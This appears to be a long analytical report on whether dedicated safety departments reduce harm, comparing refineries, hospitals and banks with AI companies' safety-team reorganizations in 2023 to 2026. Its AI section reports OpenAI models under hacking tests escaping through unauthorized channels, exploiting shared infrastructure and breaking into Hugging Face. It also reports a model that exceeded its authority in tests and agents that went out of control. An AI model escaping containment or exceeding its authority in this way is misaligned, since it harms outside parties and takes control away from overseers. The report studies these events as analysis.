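Investigators examined Texas City and the Nimrod's safety case because people had died. Their reports, like the cases Monteiro and colleagues chose, therefore explain how a warning got lost but not how much an organizational structure raises the risk.

Suppose an industry has 50 refineries, of which 40 are decentralized and 10 have strong central safety offices. Each has a 2 percent chance of a major explosion every year. Over ten years we would expect eight explosions at the decentralized refineries and two at the others. Someone who read all ten investigations would find a decentralized structure in 80 percent of them, even though structure had no effect on the risk.

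Investigators also find failings that are common at sites that have had no explosion. BP's review of its 2003 safety audits of 35 business units found problems with leadership and accountability in 28. Baker's panel found significant weaknesses in process safety culture at all five refineries, four of which had not had an accident like Texas City's. These weaknesses may well have made an explosion more likely at every refinery, but an auditor couldn't have used them to predict which refinery would have one.

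The Chemical Safety Board recommended that companies review the safety effects of a merger, a budget cut or a change in reporting lines as they would review a change to a pipe. The Texas City refinery's rules already required such reviews for changes in staffing or organization, but the refinery generally assessed these changes only through informal discussions. An American survey published in 2002 found that 44 percent of chemical processing companies covered organizational changes in their review systems. If a company recorded how it expected overdue repairs, leaks and reported hazards to change before it dissolved a safety office, and then counted them afterward, it could compare the results with its predictions before anyone died. Accident investigators rarely have the records to make that comparison.

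## AI companies that dissolved or merged their safety teams, 2023 to 2026

The Columbia, Texas City and Nimrod investigators could read internal files and question managers, but only after the disasters. Outsiders have watched AI companies reorganize their safety staff as it happened, but have had to rely on leaked memos, resignation posts and short press statements. As a result, they know of many changes but few details about each.

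In early 2023, as part of 10,000 job cuts, Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, the newsletter Platformer reported. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI and said that people there, in its product teams and across the rest of the company shared responsibility for those principles. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products, according to The Information. Meta said it did this to bring them closer to the development of its main products.

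### Musk's comparison with Tesla and SpaceX

Neither company claimed that it could do without specialists. Elon Musk came much closer to claiming this in February 2026, after former employees of his AI company, xAI, told The Verge that its safety organization was effectively dead. Musk replied on X that safety is everyone's job at xAI. He dismissed safety departments as powerless and meant to calm outsiders, and he cited his companies Tesla and SpaceX as proof that a company can make very safe products without a safety department. The former employees spoke anonymously, so readers can't tell how much of xAI they had seen.

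Musk is right that safety departments can be powerless. HBOS had a risk department and NASA had a safety office, and neither could restrain the people it was supposed to check. But a company can give a powerless safety department more power, and Musk didn't explain why xAI should have no department instead.

SpaceX is a poor example for him, because it can't legally launch a rocket without someone specifically responsible for checking its safety. US launch licensing rules (14 CFR 450.103) require a launch company to maintain a safety organization with at least a mission director, who gives the final approval to proceed, and a safety official with direct access to the mission director. The safety official may examine every part of the company's ground and flight safety operations, and independently monitors whether the company follows its procedures and its licence. The mission director must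 make sure that the company addresses the official's concerns. The rule doesn't require a whole safety department, and it protects the public, not the crew. When SpaceX flies astronauts for NASA, NASA's engineers review the flight too.

Tesla fits his claim better. American carmakers certify their own cars against federal standards and don't need government approval before selling a new model, but the regulator can investigate defects afterwards and force a recall. Crashes are also common enough to count, so an engineer who designs a bad brake will probably hear about it within months. In the multitask model's terms, much of a car's safety is measurable, and a company can reward or punish its line teams for it.

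An American AI company needs no licence to release a chatbot. Some chatbot failures are easy to see, such as the sexualized images of real people that users got from xAI's Grok shortly before Musk's reply. Others are harder to see. A model that could help someone build a weapon may do no visible harm for a long time, like a chemical plant with a one in 100 chance of exploding each year. If Musk is right that his other companies manage without safety departments, they do so with outside checks and quick feedback that xAI mostly lacks.

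### OpenAI's research and advisory teams

Reporters have followed OpenAI's reorganizations more closely than other companies', partly because so many employees have left and talked. In 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to build AI smarter than people without losing control of it, and promised the team 20 percent of its computing power. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote as he left that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune later reported that the team had never received the promised computing power.

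Researchers who experiment on large models spend most of their budget on computing power. If Fortune was right, the team had lost its budget well before it stopped being a separate group, and keeping it in name only would have done little good.

In a safety update that month, OpenAI (2024) described safety as work that "has always happened across OpenAI" and promised to invest more in it. On this view, the company can close one team without doing less of the work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, gave Fortune (2024) a count that suggests otherwise. He thought that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people do, were left by August, and that people were "individually giving up". His count is rough, and people with other job titles may have taken over some of the work,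 but staff who keep their jobs in a reorganization can still decide to leave.

Superalignment did research and had no say over releases. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a cross-company committee, reviewed reports on what a new model could do and made recommendations. Company leaders made the final decision, and the board oversaw it. So of the five things a reorganization can move, closing Superalignment changed where its people worked in the company and what resources they could claim, without taking away any authority to stop a release.

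The AGI Readiness team, which OpenAI closed in October 2024, had even less formal power. It advised the company on how well OpenAI and the rest of the world could handle increasingly powerful AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving to do policy research elsewhere, partly because he expected to have more impact outside OpenAI and wanted to be less biased. He also wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*. OpenAI said it fully supported his decision.

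Brundage wrote that his colleagues would move to other teams. Fortune reported that part of the work went to OpenAI's new chief economist, but that Brundage didn't specify where the rest of the staff would go. If anything was lost, it was a team that considered the issues together, since an economist can study AI's effect on jobs very well without asking whether the company is ready for its own next model.

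OpenAI had announced a Mission Alignment team the month before, under Joshua Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported in February 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". Some writers count it as another dissolved safety team, and TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) calls it Superalignment's successor. But Platformer describes the team's purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, which is a different job from controlling a dangerous model. A count of OpenAI's dissolved safety teams therefore depends on whether it includes teams like this one, and the total means little unless readers know what each team could do.

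### From the chief executive to the research chief

The change in March 2026 received less attention but probably mattered more. The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and data centres. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, took over safety. On the same day, Altman told staff that OpenAI had finished the initial development of its next major model.

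The change put the safety teams under Chen, whose job is to produce better models, so they now answered to the head of the people whose work they checked. Provan and colleagues recommend that a company's most senior safety professional report directly to the chief executive, and OpenAI gave that up. But Altman wasn't neutral about launches either, and a chief executive who spends his weeks with investors may have no time to read a safety report. Safety staff could reasonably have preferred a less busy research chief. Which arrangement was better depends on whether they could still reach Altman when they disagreed with Chen, and OpenAI hasn't explained whether they could.

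Zeff reported in Wired on 10 July that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving after a reorganization that sought to integrate the safety and research teams. According to a memo from Chen that Wired saw, the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, previously vice-president of research and head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

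Chen gave two reasons. In the memo, he told staff that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them more often, which had made safety harder to coordinate than ever. In a separate statement to Wired, he said that safety work should be "integrated with frontier-model development" and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. TNW attributed the quotes from this statement to the memo, but Zeff, who saw the memo, attributes them to the statement.

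The reason in the statement is the familiar complaint that specialists arrive after a company has made the big decisions. The reason in the memo is speed. If a safety team needs two weeks to test a model, and the company goes from a release every six months to one every six weeks, testing grows from about 8 percent of the cycle to a third. Managers will want to overlap testing with training, which is easier to arrange when both groups have the same boss. Safety staff then work under the schedule pressure that separate review is meant to avoid.

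Chen promised a role in shaping launches, which is much weaker than a right to block one. According to TNW, critics of the merger argue that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay a product than one that reports separately.

Glaese's background counts in the merger's favour. She had led the work on alignment, which means getting models to follow human intentions, so OpenAI put safety under someone who knew the subject. But she now has to weigh progress against caution herself, much as the lone investigator in Dewatripont and Tirole's model has to look for evidence on both sides. Separate executives responsible for progress and caution would have had to take a disagreement to someone else, whereas she can settle the question without anyone else hearing about it.

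The merger may also have changed less than the headlines suggested. The newsletter writer aidatumpoint writes in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* that Glaese reports to Chen. This is thin evidence, but it fits with Chen announcing the change. If so, the safety teams were already in Chen's part of the company, and the July merger only moved them one level down and closer to the researchers.

### The dispute over Preparedness

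OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 to assess catastrophic risks. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 and gave responsibility for areas such as biology and cyber to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, but much of the arrangement isn't in dispute. A spokesperson told TNW that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) includes both accounts.

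The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, had joined OpenAI from Anthropic only in February. He stayed to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. Nobody seems to have lost their job.

So the two sides mostly disagree about a name. TNW's original article concluded that "no single team now holds the whole picture". That may be true, but if OpenAI's account is right, one person does, because all the leads report to Jain. She also runs the rest of the safety work, so she may not have time to do much with it. In the Alder and Birch example, two people at headquarters spotted the bad batch of valves because their job was to read reports from all five plants.

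OpenAI had also done something similar more than a year before the August report. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had spread preparedness work across several teams and put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). The head of Preparedness had just left the role to work on healthcare as an intern, and OpenAI had moved his predecessor to other work in July 2024. The position had three heads in about two and a half years.

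If those reports are right, the Safety Advisory Group should matter more than any of the teams. In 2024 it could only make recommendations. At the end of that summer, OpenAI turned the Safety and Security Committee it had created in May into an independent board committee, and said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Sandhini Agarwal, a five-year OpenAI veteran, chaired the advisory group in 2025, when chairs served one-year terms. Agarwal left the company in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), though someone else may have been chair by then.

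The Safety Advisory Group and the board committee probably still exist, because three employees who had left the company the week before addressed an open letter to them, among others, in October 2026. This doesn't show who is on the advisory group, how often anyone overrules it, or whether the committee has ever delayed a release.

| | Before March 2026 | After August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the safety people sit | In safety teams, with a head of Preparedness | In safety teams that share a vice-president with research, with a lead for each kind of catastrophic risk |
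| Who appraises and pays them | Managers whose chain ended with Altman | Managers who answer to Glaese, and probably through her to Chen |
| Who controls their budget | Not public | Not public |
| Who can stop a release | Company leaders, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice; a board committee can delay it | No reported change |
| Who sees the whole risk picture | The head of Preparedness and the Safety Advisory Group | Jain, by OpenAI's account, and the Safety Advisory Group if its job is the same |

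Of the items in the table, only the reporting line has clearly changed. Whether anyone can stop a release over Chen and Glaese's objections now depends heavily on a committee whose decisions outsiders can't see.

### The Hugging Face attack

Wired reported on 10 July 2026 that OpenAI had merged its safety teams. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The merger was only a few days old, so it can't have caused lapses that took longer than that to develop, though readers of the headlines could easily conclude that it led to the break-in.

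OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing several models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. The models communicated through unauthorized channels, exploited weaknesses in infrastructure they shared, reached the internet and broke into other companies' systems. Engineers must have built that infrastructure before the merger. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI models had already taken non-public data from Australian government websites in June. TNW wrote that the breakout had gone on for months, though the state says the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. On either account, the problems started before the merger.

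The March change is harder to rule out. The safety teams had been under the research chief for more than three months by then, and in principle they could have become less willing to object to a risky test. Nobody has published evidence that they did. Showing this would require evidence that a safety employee raised a concern about the testing environment and a research manager set it aside.

This case also doesn't fit very well with the picture of a safety team checking a line team, because the operation that went wrong was itself a safety test, meant to find out how dangerous the models were. A team that runs such tests has deadlines and results to produce, like any line team, so it needs someone else to check that the test is properly isolated. A company could keep its safety organization entirely separate and still have no one doing that check.

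OpenAI's behaviour afterwards is some of the best evidence for integration. It froze or slowed some research and strengthened its monitoring and isolated test environments, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*. In early August it slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities might have reached the level it calls critical. TNW noted that, regardless of the organization chart, "something inside OpenAI still stopped a model going out of the door". In late September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in internal tests.

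Before the attack, OpenAI had also paused internal use of a model on its own initiative. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which could work on a problem for a long time without help. Staff who used it saw failures that the company's tests hadn't caught, so OpenAI paused access, used the failures to write new tests, added monitoring and then let some people use the model again. This is close to what supporters of integration hope for, because the people who used the model noticed the problem and the company put the fix straight into how it builds models.

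The pauses after July are weaker evidence than they look, because the attack had been widely reported and launching another model carelessly would have been embarrassing and possibly expensive. If a company with a merged safety team would pause 80 percent of the time in those circumstances, and a company with a separate one 90 percent of the time, a pause would be almost no evidence about which structure works better. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, since it came two months later and the company gave up a planned launch while preparing to sell shares to the public. But we don't know who decided it. Integrated safety staff may have persuaded their colleagues, Altman may have stepped in, or the board committee may have used its power to delay.

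If OpenAI holds back a model in a year when no attack is in the news and a competitor is about to launch, that would be stronger evidence that its structure works.

### Three dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that two of them had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the company's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit. METR and another research organization, Redwood Research, had examined internal records of the attack, and they published their reports on 26 August alongside OpenAI's own (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

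The two sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and that the stated reason was how they handled information, but disagree about the rest. Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then walked him out. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations and implied he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.

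OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers had described in their letter. It said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, it had never fired anyone for that, and it still wanted outside assessors. It gave no specifics because it generally keeps individual employment matters private. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the full reply.

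Outsiders can't settle this from what the two sides have published. A company may have good reasons both to fire someone and to keep the details private, but a company that wanted to punish an inconvenient employee would give the same short statement. A separate safety organization wouldn't have removed the problem, since its staff can also mishandle secrets.

OpenAI published its defence of the dismissals as "a note from our research leaders". The reporting line matters here because, whatever the three did, the people running the company's research could both remove them and judge whether the removal was fair. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards wanted banks to get the agreement of their non-executive directors before dismissing their head of risk. That rule would not have covered the three, since none of them was head of anything, but OpenAI could extend the idea. The board's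 safety committee could read the evidence and publish only whether it supports the dismissals, which would reveal no secrets.

The effect on the remaining staff doesn't depend on who is right. Wang wrote that the message to them was that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside groups could be next. Even an OpenAI researcher who believes the company's account doesn't know how much contact with METR is too much, so she may well talk to METR less.

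### Assessors from outside

An outside reviewer who doesn't report to research leaders could make up for some of the independence a safety team loses by reporting to them. On 12 September 2026, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, following a similar commitment by Anthropic. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms.

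| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward | Narrower than the survey METR proposed; a second assessment depends on further agreement |
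| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo and METR are serious organizations with real access. Apollo can see unreleased models, training data and records of suspicious behaviour. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed training run. thezvi thinks OpenAI deserves credit because nobody forced it to do this.

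The four outside groups have less access than an OpenAI employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

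An engineer might know that a colleague switched off a monitor to finish a training run on time. If she and an assessor worked together freely, she could mention it at lunch. Under these rules, she has to be on the list or tell the company that she wants to talk. The month before, OpenAI had fired Korbak, by his account because of how he talked to an assessor. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that there are no established standards for this kind of work yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

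The pump company model roughly illustrates how much a narrow scope weakens review. An independent reviewer who examined every version cut the share of dangerous versions released from 10 percent to 2 percent. If she could examine only a third of them, the share would be 7.3 percent (0.10 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 0.2)), which is worse than the 6 percent under the half-captured reviewer who saw every version. A company can give a reviewer full independence and still get little benefit if it restricts what she sees.

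thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An internal auditor in a bank would start with that question. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027 that would cover how test results influence decisions to release a model, which may close part of this gap. OpenAI decides how to respond to the assessors' findings.

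OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer down. Goodfire's findings are meant chiefly for OpenAI's researchers, so it looks more like a specialist contractor than an independent reviewer. Its work could still be very useful, as Woods's idea of an involved safety group suggests.

All three dismissed researchers said the announcement fell short of Altman's promise. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. The researchers have an obvious grievance against OpenAI, but the terms are plainly narrower than the promise.

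### California's complaint

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI the day it announced its assessors. He blames the Hugging Face attack on a company culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state claims that OpenAI misled the public about its safety and that its testing is a public nuisance. It wants a court to order changes, impose penalties of $2,500 per violation and make the company give up any profits from unlawful conduct.

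IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI disclosed more than 80 occasions during testing when it lost control of autonomous agents. These aren't 80 cyberattacks, and nobody has independently confirmed them. The number is also hard to interpret alone, because a company that looks hard for such incidents and reports them will have more to disclose than one that doesn't look, and there is no comparable count for any of OpenAI's rivals.

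OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He cited the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had added. No court has ruled on these claims.

Bonta's explanation is about culture. Hopkins would consider it incomplete because he thinks culture follows from structure. Bonta hasn't publicly tied the attack to the March change or the July merger, and the dates would make it hard to blame the merger. But if the case goes forward, the state can demand internal documents, as investigators did at NASA and BP. Those could show whether anyone at OpenAI objected to the test environment before July, whom they told, and whether the person they told was also responsible for finishing a model.

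## Hospitals, banks and employers: what measured comparisons show

Any documents the California case produces will describe one company after one accident. To learn how much an organization's structure affects its risk, researchers have to measure harm at many organizations, including those where nothing went wrong, or at one organization before and after its structure changes.

Measuring the effect of closing a safety office is nearly impossible for refineries, because major explosions are so rare. Suppose that closing the office doubles a refinery's yearly chance of a major explosion, from 0.5 percent to 1 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this with the usual statistical test, a researcher would need about 4,700 years of operation with a safety office and 4,700 without one. That means watching 470 refineries of each kind for ten years. The most useful comparisons come from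 hospitals and banks, because hospital patients catch infections and suffer drug errors far more often than refineries explode, and bank shares have bad days every month.

### Infection control staff in 338 hospitals

Patients can catch infections in hospital, such as a urinary infection from a catheter. During the 1960s and 1970s, more and more American hospitals appointed people to track and prevent such infections. According to Dixon, in *Control of Health-Care–Associated Infections, 1961–2011*, many were staff nurses and laboratory workers who retrained, often in a week-long course at the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency. They usually worked under a hospital epidemiologist, typically a pathologist or infectious disease physician who did the job part time and sometimes without pay. So they were specialists with their own supervisor, but they did not form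 a powerful department.

The evidence that hospital infection control programs worked was mostly anecdotal, so CDC began the Study on the Efficacy of Nosocomial Infection Control (SENIC). Robert Haley and his colleagues published its main results in 1985. They sorted hospitals into 16 groups by how closely each watched for infections and how hard it worked to control them, as *Progress report on the evaluation of the efficacy of infection surveillance* (1981) describes. They then estimated infection rates from the records of 339,044 patients admitted to 338 hospitals in 1970 or in 1975 and 1976. Comparing hospitals' earlier and later rates helps separate the effect of a program from lasting differences between hospitals, such as how sick their patients tend to be.

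Hospitals with the most effective infection control programs cut their infection rates by about 32 percent, according to CDC's *Public Health Focus*. These programs gave proper weight to both surveillance and control, had a trained hospital epidemiologist and at least one full-time infection control practitioner for every 250 beds, and told surgeons their patients' wound infection rates. Talbot, Baliga and colleagues (2025) note in the *SHEA/APIC/IDSA/PIDS multisociety position paper* that rates rose 18 percent over the same years in hospitals with weaker programs or none.

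SENIC is probably the best evidence that dedicated safety staff reduce harm, but its serious weakness is that the hospitals chose their own programs. A hospital whose managers cared enough to hire infection control staff may have improved in other ways too. The researchers also probably assembled the 32 percent figure from separate estimates for each of the four major types of infection, because only 0.2 percent of American hospitals in the mid-1970s had programs effective against all four. A random sample of 338 hospitals would contain one such hospital or none.

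An infection control office achieves little if the hospital leaves out the practices that work, as the years after SENIC's survey show. The main accrediting body for hospitals began requiring infection control programs in 1976, and by the early 1990s virtually every American hospital had one. Yet hospitals prevented only about 6 percent of infections in the mid-1970s and 9 percent in 1983, when they could have prevented 32 percent. Many had hired specialists without passing on their findings to the people who could use them. *Update from the SENIC project. Hospital infection control* (1985) found that the share of hospitals telling surgeons their own infection rates had fallen from 19 to 13 percent.

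These weak programs may still have been worth having. CDC estimated that a program would pay for itself once it prevented about 6 percent of a hospital's infections, because infections were so expensive to treat. That is some reason to keep a weak safety office, at least where small improvements save money every year.

### More staff and more recorded infections

*Hospital Context Determinants of Variability in Healthcare-Associated Infection Prevalence* found that hospitals with more infection control staff per bed had more recorded infections. The additional staff may have found infections that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, or hospitals may have hired more staff because they already had a problem. Earlier research suggests that close surveillance raises recorded rates at first and lowers them after about five years.

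A ward can appear safer than it is because it misses infections. *Effects of Expanding Infection Control Team Functions on Device-Associated HAIs* describes an internal medicine ward that routinely used urinary catheters but recorded no urinary infections from them. The hospital's infection control team attributed this to poor detection.

SENIC's researchers avoided part of this problem by estimating infections from patients' records instead of each hospital's own count. But an infection control program might also lead staff to write fuller notes, and a reader would then find more infections in them. *Effect of an infection surveillance and control program on the accuracy* describes a separate experiment in one hospital to check for this.

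When a company closes its safety office, reported hazards may fall the following year because the people who used to write the reports have gone. A fair comparison needs someone outside the reorganized teams to count hazards the same way before and after.

Modern studies have not settled how many specialists a hospital needs. A 2024 study by APIC, the professional association for infection control staff, examined 390 hospitals using a new online calculator. Becker's Hospital Review's *Lower infection prevention staffing linked to HAI rates* reports that 25 percent of hospitals with fewer staff than the calculator recommended had elevated rates of urinary infections from catheters, compared with 7 percent of the others. The study can't show whether the low staffing or the high infection rates came first, and APIC's members benefit if hospitals hire more of them.

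The typical hospital in the study had one infection control specialist for every 121 beds, according to HealthDay's *Novel Calculator Aids Infection Prevention and Control Staffing* (2024). That is about twice the staffing level SENIC found effective, yet the calculator rated 79 percent of the hospitals as understaffed. Both judgements could be right, because the job has grown since the 1970s. But Pogorzelska-Maziarz, Monsees and colleagues (2025), in *Infection Preventionist and Hospital Epidemiologist Staffing in Acute Care Hospitals*, note that there is still little data on which staffing levels are effective.

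### Trials with nurses on the wards

Some researchers have assigned infection control teams at random, which addresses the objection that motivated hospitals choose good programs. Thandar, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of Infection Control Teams in Reducing Healthcare-Associated Infections*, found nine such trials in hospital wards, dialysis units and nursing homes. The three trials that could be combined showed 35 percent fewer infections with a team, with a plausible range from 55 percent fewer to 7 percent more. The estimate is close to SENIC's, but the trials were too small and too open to bias to confirm it, and they don't show that the teams were useless.

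The results may have depended on what the teams did. Patients had about half as many infections in the trials where teams tracked infections, while infections hardly changed in the trial where the team taught staff and monitored how they worked. This difference could be chance, but it fits SENIC's finding that hospitals need to count infections as well as tell people to be careful.

Five of the nine trials used link nurses, ward nurses who also act for the infection control team and work under its supervision. In the two trials with comparable figures, nurses followed infection control practices 17 percent more often when their ward had a link nurse. Link nurses are close to being embedded specialists with an outside boss, but they keep their ordinary jobs, so the ward's manager presumably still has a large say in their careers.

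Other studies of link nurses are weaker. *Infection control link nurses in acute care hospitals* includes a Japanese university hospital where the monthly rate of MRSA, a drug-resistant infection, fell from 6.3 to 5.0 percent after link nurses started work. The hospital had no comparison group, and unusually high rates often fall on their own.

The most impressive results for integration come from intensive care. In the mid-2000s, one group of units in the Pittsburgh area and another in Michigan each cut bloodstream infections from catheters in large veins by roughly 65 percent, Dixon reports. Staff from many units made the improvement themselves by working together on a fairly simple set of measures. Outside researchers took part in both projects, however. In Michigan, nurses could also stop a doctor who skipped a step in a non-emergency procedure, and the hospitals' infection control specialists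 helped collect the figures.

### A pharmacist on the morning round

Hospital pharmacists often check a prescription after the doctor has written it. Lucian Leape and colleagues tested having a pharmacist present while the doctor decides what to prescribe, at a large teaching hospital in Boston (*Pharmacist participation on physician rounds and adverse drug events*, 1999). A senior pharmacist joined the rounds of a medical intensive care unit, stayed for the rest of the morning to answer questions and was on call through the day. The hospital's coronary care unit carried on as before and served as the comparison.

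The researchers looked for preventable harm from prescribing errors in the records of 75 randomly chosen patients from each unit in each period, except for the coronary unit's first period, when they used 50.

| Preventable harm per 1,000 patient-days | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unit with the pharmacist | 10.4 | 3.5 |
| Coronary unit | 10.9 | 12.4 |

In a full ten-bed unit, the fall would mean about 13 such injuries a year instead of 38. The main weakness is that only one unit in one hospital tried the change. The effect might have been smaller with a less capable pharmacist or less welcoming doctors.

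The result supports the complaint that specialists usually arrive too late. It also suggests that a specialist can have great influence without a veto, because the doctors accepted 362 of the pharmacist's 366 recommendations. But changing a dose takes a doctor almost no effort. Shutting a refinery unit for four days is much more disruptive, so we can't assume that managers would accept 99 percent of a safety engineer's recommendations.

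The pharmacist in the trial was probably an embedded specialist with an outside boss, since hospital pharmacists usually belong to a pharmacy department with its own head. The trial didn't test a pharmacist whose pay and promotion depended on the intensive care doctors, so we don't know whether the outside boss contributed to the result.

Pharmacists seem to help on ordinary wards too. Kucukarslan, Peters and Mlynarek (2003), in *Pharmacists on rounding teams reduce preventable adverse drug events*, studied general medicine units at Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit. Pharmacists reduced preventable drug harm there by 78 percent, according to *Study confirms importance of hands-on patient care* (2003).

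A much larger trial, published in March 2026, suggests a limit to what such programs can add. It enrolled about 6,300 patients and gave half of them a program in which pharmacists reviewed their medicines before they left hospital and followed up afterwards (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). According to Mass General Brigham, both groups already had good checks on their medicines, which may have limited the program's effect. In the pump company model, too, a second reviewer catches fewer problems when the first is already careful. The program did seem to help patients who understood little about their medicines and often didn't take them as prescribed. Their unplanned use of health care fell from 29 to 18 percent. Because this result comes from one subgroup, it needs another trial before a hospital relies on it.

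### Risk officers at 72 banks

The inquiry into HBOS and other British banks concentrated on those that had done badly. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) compared 72 large American banking groups, including ones that did well, before and during the same crisis.

Ellul and Yerramilli used each group's public filings to score its risk management on an index. The index covers whether the group had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive officer and one of the five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covers whether an independent member of the board's risk committee had worked in finance and whether the committee met more often than average. Their main measure of danger, which they call tail risk, was the average fall in a group's share price on its worst 5 percent of trading days.

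Groups that scored one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had 10.64 percent lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, as well as fewer bad loans and higher profits. Ellul and Yerramilli also followed the groups from 1995 to 2010 and found that when a group's own score rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk the next year was about 13 percent lower. That would reduce the average fall on the worst days from 4.7 percent to about 4.1 percent, which is useful but leaves most of the loss.

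A cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and take fewer risks, without the officer causing the caution. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this. The banking groups hit hardest by the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade, and didn't strengthen it any more than the others. Further tests suggested that changes in a bank's appetite for risk couldn't explain the whole effect, but they admit that the explanations are very hard to separate.

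It is also unclear what the stronger risk officers did. Groups with higher scores seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but the difference was not statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the disproportionately large holdings of the very largest banks.

Only 40 percent of the groups had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all of them did by 2008. By then, the useful differences between banks were in the officer's rank and pay and in the board's attention to risk. Over the whole period, the risk officer was among the five best-paid people in only about a fifth of the yearly observations. Ellul and Yerramilli also cite an earlier study, which found that lenders had lower mortgage default rates when risk managers received a larger share of the top executives' pay.

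Ellul and Yerramilli describe their index as a measure of strength and independence, but it doesn't record whom the chief risk officer reported to, who appraised the officer or who could dismiss them. A well-paid officer may depend on the chief executive for that pay, so the index reflects standing more than independence.

### Named people and general exhortation

"Safety is everyone's job" is partly a claim that people will act if managers remind them often enough. One of the best tests of that idea is a study of diversity in management. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) used federal data on the workforces of 708 private American workplaces from 1971 to 2002 to examine which employer efforts had brought more white women, black women and black men into management.

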